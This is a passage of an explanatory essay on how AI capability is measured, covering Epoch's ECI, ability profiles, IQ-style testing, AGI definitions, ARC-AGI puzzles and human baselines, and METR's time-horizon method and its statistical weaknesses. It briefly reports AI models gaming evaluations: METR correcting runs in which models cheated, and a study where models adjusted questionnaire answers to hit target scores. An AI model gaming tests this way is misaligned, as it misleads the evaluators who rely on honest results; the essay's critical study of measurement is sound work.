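A model's score also depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any questions. They think their own selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Another equally reasonable selection could therefore change the order of models with similar scores. Tuning a model to well-known benchmarks also raises its ECI. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more. If so,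 those models are further behind the leading closed ones than their scores suggest.

### A profile of abilities

The alternative to a single score is a profile, which rates a model on several abilities separately. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) presents one of the most detailed. Its method starts by rating questions on 18 scales for what they demand, such as quantitative reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has a written description of every level. A language model used these descriptions to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.

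They then tested 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much as the ECI gives 50% when capability equals difficulty. An ECI of 150 describes a model's position relative to other models, but each level on these scales has its own definition. On the quantitative scale, for example, a level describes the reasoning a question requires.

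Profiles can also explain failures that a single number cannot. Suppose two questions are equally hard for models in general, but one needs an obscure fact and the other a long calculation. A model with wide knowledge and weak arithmetic will probably answer the first and fail the second. The ECI formula, applied to questions, would give the model the same chance of answering each one correctly.

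To test whether this extra detail helps, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's 18 ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. The predictions were right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because if a model answers 75% of the questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 75% of the time. More informatively, the ratings gave better predictions than programs that worked directly from the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks not used in training.

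The profile still depends on human choices, since Zhou and colleagues decided which 18 demands to rate, and a language model did the rating using their descriptions. The 18 scores also may not be independent of each other. If most of them rise together as models improve, the profile will rank models much as a single number does, and its main advantage will be predicting which questions a particular model gets wrong.

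## Can humans and machines be measured on the same scale?

An IQ ranks a person among other people, and the ECI ranks a model among other models, so neither shows how a model compares with a person. Some researchers give models the tests made for people, or score them on a list of human abilities. Others have tried to define intelligence without mentioning people, or to write puzzles that are equally new to people and machines.

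### What an IQ would mean for a language model

To convert right answers on an IQ test to an IQ, a tester uses the publisher's table for the test-taker's age. A language model has no age, so the tester would have to choose an age group for it. If 40 right answers is one standard deviation above average for people in their twenties and two above for people in their seventies, a model with 40 right answers would get an IQ of 115 or 130, depending on the choice. Either number would mean only that the model outscored a certain share of that age group.

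For people an IQ means more, because their scores on different cognitive tests tend to rise together. That pattern may not hold in machines. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a striking case. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet it did badly at simple puzzle games that people usually learn in minutes. (Part of the reason was the software that connected it to the games.)

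The same question can also require different abilities from a person and a machine. Repeating a string of digits tests a person's memory, but a model can copy the digits from its input. Legg and Hutter write in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that tests designed for people are clearly inappropriate for a monkey or a new learning algorithm. No one has established measurement invariance between people and models.

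Models may also have been trained on the test questions. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall items, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. Any published IQ question carries the same risk, though the study did not cover IQ tests. For MMLU, the 57-subject exam, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording the questions lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, and by nearly 20 in law and ethics. Some of that drop could come from harder wording, which would lower people's scores too.

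### A score based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the norming sample with a fixed standard. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, lists tasks for each, and gives each ability 10% of the total score.

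| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
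| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A person with GPT-5's profile would be a capable mathematician with severe amnesia. The total is not a percentile, so 57% doesn't mean GPT-5 outperforms 57% of adults. The total also isn't meant to predict how much work AI can automate. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but not a fixed set of questions, so assessors can use the best tests available at the time. This protects the measure from saturation and leaked questions, but two assessors could reach different totals for the same model.

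The result depends on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. If mathematics counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5 would score 62%. If storing long-term memories counted for 20% instead, it would score 51%. An arithmetic mean also lets high scores offset low ones. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative that rewards balance. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is one way to do this. It would give GPT-5 a total of zero because GPT-5 scores zero on one ability.

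*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that a developer can't pass by excelling at a favourable few. It also finds gaps in the definition, which doesn't require coping with new conditions (a different matter from covering many abilities), leaves out the ability to act independently, and doesn't specify whether a model may rely on prompting.

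The categories come from correlations between people's test scores. Models' abilities may not divide into the same categories, given the zero for memory storage and full marks for mathematics, but this is still an open question.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, human or not. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned their definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

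Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

Here π is the agent and Υ is its intelligence. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

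No one can calculate Υ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and even a single K can be impossible to work out. To prove that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will stop.

A program's length also depends on the language it is written in or, in theoretical terms, the reference machine that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, while agent B does the reverse.

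| | Bits for the maze | Bits for the card game | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference machine 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.114 | 0.027 |
| Reference machine 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.027 | 0.114 |

The ranking has reversed even though the agents are the same. Program lengths on any two reference machines differ by at most a constant number of bits, but a difference of just ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that, for any computable agent, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

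*Universal Intelligence* says that a definition should ideally be formal, objective and usable as a practical test, but the formula fully meets only the first aim. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest of several hypotheses consistent with the data is preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* also rejects this reasoning, because an agent that is good at simple environments may be bad at the complicated ones people care about.

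### The dispute over analogies

A more practical approach is to write problems that neither people nor machines have met before. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave OpenAI's GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem. One was a text version of Raven's matrices, with digits in place of shapes. In another, the test-taker sees *a b c d* change to *a b c e* and has to change *i j k l* in the same way. GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of the problems, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

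A commentary, *Response* (2023), argued that their methods could not establish such an ability. It also pointed out that assuming human standards apply to language models requires evidence.

The rival explanation was that GPT-3's training data contained many similar problems. To test this, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet and showed the new order to both people and models. If the alphabet begins *a, c, b*, the letter after *a* is *c*. In their 2024 results, people still did well on these problems, but the scores of GPT-3 and its successors fell sharply.

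Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that a shuffled alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. They reported that GPT-4 could solve the problems once it was able to write and run code. If so, scores on the altered problems partly reflected counting ability, an example of what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. Familiarity with the alphabet could also have raised scores on the original problems, which is a similar weakness.

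All these models are now several generations old. The leading models of late 2026 get nearly full marks on harder puzzles that also require finding a rule from a few examples.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

Those puzzles come from François Chollet, an AI researcher who argued in 2019 that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a task. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the learner already knows, how much practice it gets and how different the new tasks are from the old. If two students reach the same standard in Spanish, one after 50 hours and the other after 500, the faster student is more intelligent by this definition, unless that student already spoke Italian. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue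 about the idea, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is only this kind of efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one sign of it.

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be that objects fall to the bottom. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. The test is meant to make prior knowledge irrelevant, although the definition would require measuring that knowledge and subtracting it.

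*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark rose from 20% in 2020 to only about 34% by early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in between. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 88% at an estimated cost of $20,000 a puzzle. On the second version, whose puzzles combine several interacting rules, leading models scored no more than about 3% in May 2025.

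The third version, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no rules and no goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level of a game by the number of actions it took:

level score = (actions by the typical successful person / actions by the model)², up to a maximum of 115%

A model that needs twice as many actions as people to finish a level scores 25% on it, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, with three times as many actions as people, would score 1/15 × 1/9, or 0.7%. The best model in March 2026 scored 0.5%.

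Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with another version, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, explains the difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard software carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

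Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that a widely quoted comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixes the effects of the harness and the model. But the title overstates the harness's role. On the standard software alone, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so the newer model was much better at the games.

The standard software is better for comparing companies' models, because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. The adapter also differs from software written for particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one such program raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

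The table combines scores from ARC Prize with the standard-software results that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports.

| Test | GPT-6.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | 70.3% | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 100% | 97.7% |

These scores don't show that the models learn as efficiently as people in Chollet's sense. Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of the success on the first two versions of ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a grid of plain numbers, its output matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt hadn't mentioned them.

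The third version uses games unlike the published examples to make practice less useful. Its score counts only actions inside the game, not the model's thinking between moves or its earlier training. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a run that cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which is strong evidence that it can work out an unfamiliar game in few moves. But it had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

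### How well people do on ARC

ARC Prize has described both newer versions as 100% solvable by humans, which describes the puzzles and not an average person's score. For the second version, it means that at least two testers solved at least part of each puzzle. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, uses the same data to estimate an average score of roughly 53%. In the set used to score models, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. The 98% that ARC Prize lists for people on the first version is the score of one person who attempted every puzzle. In an independent study, 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the first version's public evaluation puzzles.

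The post suggests that some puzzles in the second version may have several valid answers, and its author predicted that no score would ever exceed 95%. GPT-6.2 has since scored higher than that, so at most a few of the puzzles can be too ambiguous to solve.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. *momom2's shortform*, by a forum commenter, compares the claim of 100% to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The criticism has some merit because ARC Prize kept a game if two of about ten testers finished it, and a very hard game can pass that check by luck. If only one person in ten could finish a game, at least two of ten testers would still finish it 26% of the time.

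The baseline for actions also comes only from people who completed the level, so a model that scores 100% has matched the typical successful player, which is a higher standard than the typical player.

### What a fair human baseline needs

A human baseline should come from the people named in the claim. A machine said to be "better than the average adult" should be compared with a sample of adults, and one said to be "better than a radiologist" with radiologists. ARC Prize recruited members of the public with varied jobs and education, but tested them all in San Francisco. On ARC-AGI-1, o3's preview score of 76% on its cheaper setting was above the online workers' average but well below the 97% and 98% scored by the first two testers. Whether o3 had reached human level therefore depended on which people it was compared with. The sets of puzzles also differed, which makes the scores harder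 to compare.

Pay affects how hard people try. ARC Prize's testers received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished, so they could earn more by abandoning a hard game for an easier one. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that some people did so repeatedly, and that the researchers excluded their sessions. Players had 20 minutes for a game before the staff prompted them to stop, but the median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, so many people evidently gave up early. The 42% completion rate therefore probably understates what they could have done with more reason to persist.

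People and models should also have comparable information and tools, or the report should describe the differences. ARC Prize gave both the same instructions and told neither that this was an ARC test. In one set of tasks described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), people could use AI tools, which may have raised the human scores.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers who give a human baseline to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and what conditions they worked under. Developers without a baseline should explain why and justify whatever they compare the model with instead. Few benchmark reports would meet that standard. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those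 stated how long people had to answer.

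## What does the length of task an AI can complete tell us?

Working time can put people and models on the same scale, and unlike a point on the ECI, an hour has a meaning outside the test. If a programming job takes a skilled engineer two hours, a tester can call it a two-hour task and see whether a model can complete it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, built a measure on this idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, has one of about 12 hours.

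### From timed tasks to a horizon

The current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or failure. In a typical task, the test-taker writes a function, or trains a program to sort items into categories.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the task, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A typical task gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts. If one person took 1 hour and another took 4, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

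Next, METR runs the model about six times on each task as an agent, which means the model can use software tools and act over many steps. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated and correct those runs' scores.

METR then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter IRT formula, except that difficulty is the logarithm of human time rather than an estimate from test-takers' answers. The fitted h and β are the values that make the model's record of successes and failures most likely, with less weight given to each task from a large family of similar ones.

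When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the chance is 67% on a 30-minute task and 33% on a two-hour task. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. With h at 60 minutes and β at 1, the 80% horizon is 60 × 0.25 = 15 minutes. With β at 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the 80% horizon is 60 × 0.0625, or under 4 minutes.

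| Success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 3 minutes 45 seconds |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they complete short tasks. In a March 2026 analysis, METR put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

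The formula will also produce a 99% horizon, but the data can't support one. A METR researcher estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of the tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could succeed on more than 98% of them, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### What the number does not mean

That estimate comes from a January 2026 note in which a METR researcher, one of the original paper's main authors, tried to correct common misreadings. A five-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the model can complete, measured in hours of human labour, and is often misread as how long the model can work alone. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, so a model might finish a five-hour task in one hour.

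A long task also has to be a single piece of work. As METR puts it, solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system is a better example of a long task, because each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

A model's chance of success varies widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of what makes a particular task hard for a model therefore depends on something other than its length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*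 (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 models. Repeated runs of one model on one task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with the 60% or so expected if length were all that mattered.

An employer can't safely hand an AI every task shorter than its time horizon. The AI fails half its attempts at tasks as long as the horizon, and a METR researcher notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The people METR timed were also new to the material. Someone who knows a project well might do in 20 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

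These horizons are for software work, and models have quite different horizons for other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and programming contests. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The January note puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

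For some kinds of task, the time humans take hardly predicts whether a model will succeed, so a time horizon has no useful meaning. METR found this for questions about videos. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success at it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles and finds it useful for ranking models. But it treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the choice of human baseline, not as fixed properties of the model.

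### How good are the human times?

The time people take to complete a task varies a lot from one person to the next. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Averaging four independent attempts would reduce that to a factor of about 1.6. For tasks without a successful human attempt, METR relies on an estimate by a researcher or an expert, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four.

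Nguyen and Fithian find that 29% of the tasks use such substitute values. The share would be higher without the suite's 66 very short tasks, which are easy to time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that only 96 of the other 162 tasks have lengths that come from human attempts, so about 41% rely on estimates. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks. METR's January 2026 announcement of the current suite gave measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than 8 hours.

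METR's procedure makes some tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose one person finishes a task in 2 hours, another finishes in 3, and two others give up after 6. METR would record about 2.4 hours, although half of those who tried needed more than 6 hours or could not do it at all. METR leaves the failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Its pay scheme also encouraged people to hurry and gave them little reason to double-check their work. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and for beating everyone else's time.

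Other factors make tasks look longer than they are. The people METR timed were skilled, but METR's researcher thinks top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Random error also inflates the longest recorded times, just as good luck inflates the highest test scores. Tasks listed at 20 hours probably take somewhat less time than that on average, so a model that completes them gets too much credit.

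To estimate how much random error in the human times affects the horizons, METR added more of it, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The result suggests that Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25 to 40% lower. But the extrapolation is uncertain, and for the leading models METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

### The shape of the curve

Because of a flaw in METR's curve, a model's horizon can fall when the model succeeds at more easy tasks. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail easy ones. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length, which raises the horizon.

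METR demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Someone who followed only the 50% horizon would have concluded that the model had got worse.

A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included a regularisation term, which penalised steep curves. Statisticians often use such terms to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but this one made every curve too shallow. It raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered the 80% horizons. When METR removed its effect, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

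METR then tried about ten other curves and fitting methods on Opus 4.6. The resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. A simple method that gives all models the same slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Using the same slope removes some random error, since a few odd failures can no longer tilt one model's curve. But it assumes that all models become less reliable at the same rate as tasks get longer.

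### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All versions of METR's formula assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They estimated each task's difficulty from both its human time and the models' results, and used a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time.

Over the full range, longer tasks are clearly harder for models, which supports METR's basic idea. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, though, difficulty barely rises with length, so a small improvement can raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger improvement.

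Their estimates predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's method on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizons for those models lie outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. Today's leading models have much longer horizons, so the finding changes theirs little. But difficulty may not rise steadily with length beyond the longest tasks in the present suite. If it rises little among week-long tasks, as it does between 2 and 15 minutes, a small improvement in a model could produce a large jump in its horizon.

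Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model, as in other IRT analyses, without converting it to human time. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's original horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of the models' relative ability, even where it gives the wrong number of minutes.

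### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

Most of these problems change how long the horizons are but have little effect on how fast they grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data treating the human times as uncertain, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which is how long the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

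The table sets these results beside METR's own checks.

| Change to the method | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Take account of failed human attempts | Up 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Consistent error in human times | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | ErnestScribbler |
| Limit all task lengths to 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models | METR |
| Use other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models | METR |
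| Leave out the public tasks | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, usually 5–10% either way for others | METR |

An error that scales every human time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, which depends only on the ratios between horizons. Suppose three models released six months apart have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. If every human time should be 2.3 times as long, the horizons become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, which still double every six months.

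An error that grows with task length distorts the measured doubling time more than one that is the same percentage at every length, but the wide range of task lengths limits the distortion. The lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two compared with the shortest, and the error grew steadily in between, models that crossed the whole range would have made 12.3 doublings instead of 13.3. The true doubling time would then be only about 8% longer than the measured one.

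This reasoning is weaker for short periods because recent models differ mainly on long tasks, and few people have been timed on those. METR's researcher credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that a systematic error in the estimates for long tasks could distort the measured speed-up in progress in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises another possibility, which the available data can't test. If stronger engineers tended to attempt the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

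One critic, in *How to game the METR plot*, argues that the logistic formula almost guarantees a steady trend. A commenter on the same post replied that many other curves give the same exponential growth. The reply is the more convincing, since METR's fit doesn't use release dates at all. (Whether that growth will continue is a separate matter, and *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes four models that fit the past equally well and disagree about the future.)

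### Horizons compared with work inside companies

An error of a factor of two matters little for studying the trend, but it matters for deciding which work to give a model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the real error is far larger. Naam converted the ECI score of the leading model on 1 September 2026 into a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. From OpenAI's and Google's records of their own internal work, Naam derives 80% horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The converted horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's.

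The 26.7-hour figure is projected from another index, not measured by METR, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. An 80% horizon is also extremely sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, roughly the values for Opus 4.6, has an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes. If 15% of the tasks in a company's records were impossible, perhaps because the instructions lacked an essential fact, the same model would have to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. Its horizon at 94% is about 7 minutes, so the impossible tasks would reduce its measured 80% horizon to a tenth of its original length.

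Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. Such tasks could explain much of the difference, but the difference would still matter, because an employee who receives a badly described task still has to deal with it. METR's suite leaves such tasks out by design, so its horizons measure what a model can do with clear, self-contained instructions. Naam is right that many people have taken them to measure more than that.

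### Running out of hard tasks

METR's estimates have become less precise as models have improved. To calculate a confidence interval, METR draws random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, recalculates the horizon for each sample, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. The interval used to run from about half the estimate to about double it. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes and the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

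*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure of 12 hours literally. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours is outside the range of the data. To locate a 50% point, researchers need both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, and the suite had few tasks that Opus 4.6 usually failed.

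A handful of tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. METR has published 34 of its tasks and keeps the rest private. Without the public ones, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 passed on every run and Opus 4.5 never passed. The gain was probably real, though narrower than the change in the horizon suggests. It looks like contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 is also good at similar problems elsewhere.

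In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. A month later it tested a successor, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. According to METR's June 2026 report, the tasks were too easy to set one. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, though it sometimes misunderstood subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

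METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It drew on the model's visible mistakes, on earlier models and on information from Anthropic, because the task results alone could not support that conclusion. METR used similar evidence in its November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, where it judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. It relied mainly on a single task about training a small language model quickly, a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic's researchers. Such a judgement may well be correct, but another organisation could not repeat it as it could repeat a benchmark.

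### Longer tasks and research speed

METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

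The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. In one, they had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Including such tasks reduces what Messick called construct underrepresentation, since research includes deciding what is worth doing. But a program can't mark them, so the results depend on how much human judges agree.

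METR has also begun to measure how much faster people work with a better model. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which every participant tried to speed up the same program for further training an AI model. Participants worked with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random, for eight hours of active human time. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the results that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

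This method doesn't require an estimate of how long the job takes an unaided person, and it can compare models that are too capable for the task suite to measure. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the better model went to better engineers, provided that enough people take part. However, the pilot compared only two models on one job, making a program run faster, and Opus 4.6 had already done unusually well at that kind of work. The speed-up might be larger or smaller for choosing an experiment or interpreting its results.

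## Does prediction error on text measure a model's intelligence?

METR needs harder tasks whenever the old ones become too easy for models, but anyone can measure prediction error on text a model hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published its figures for this measure and proposed using it to limit how capable AI systems may become. Anthropic replied twelve days later with its own figures and several objections.

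### Loss and perplexity

A language model predicts text in pieces called tokens, each of which may be a common word or part of a rare one. A model's pretraining loss is its average error in predicting the next token, before reinforcement learning and other later training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

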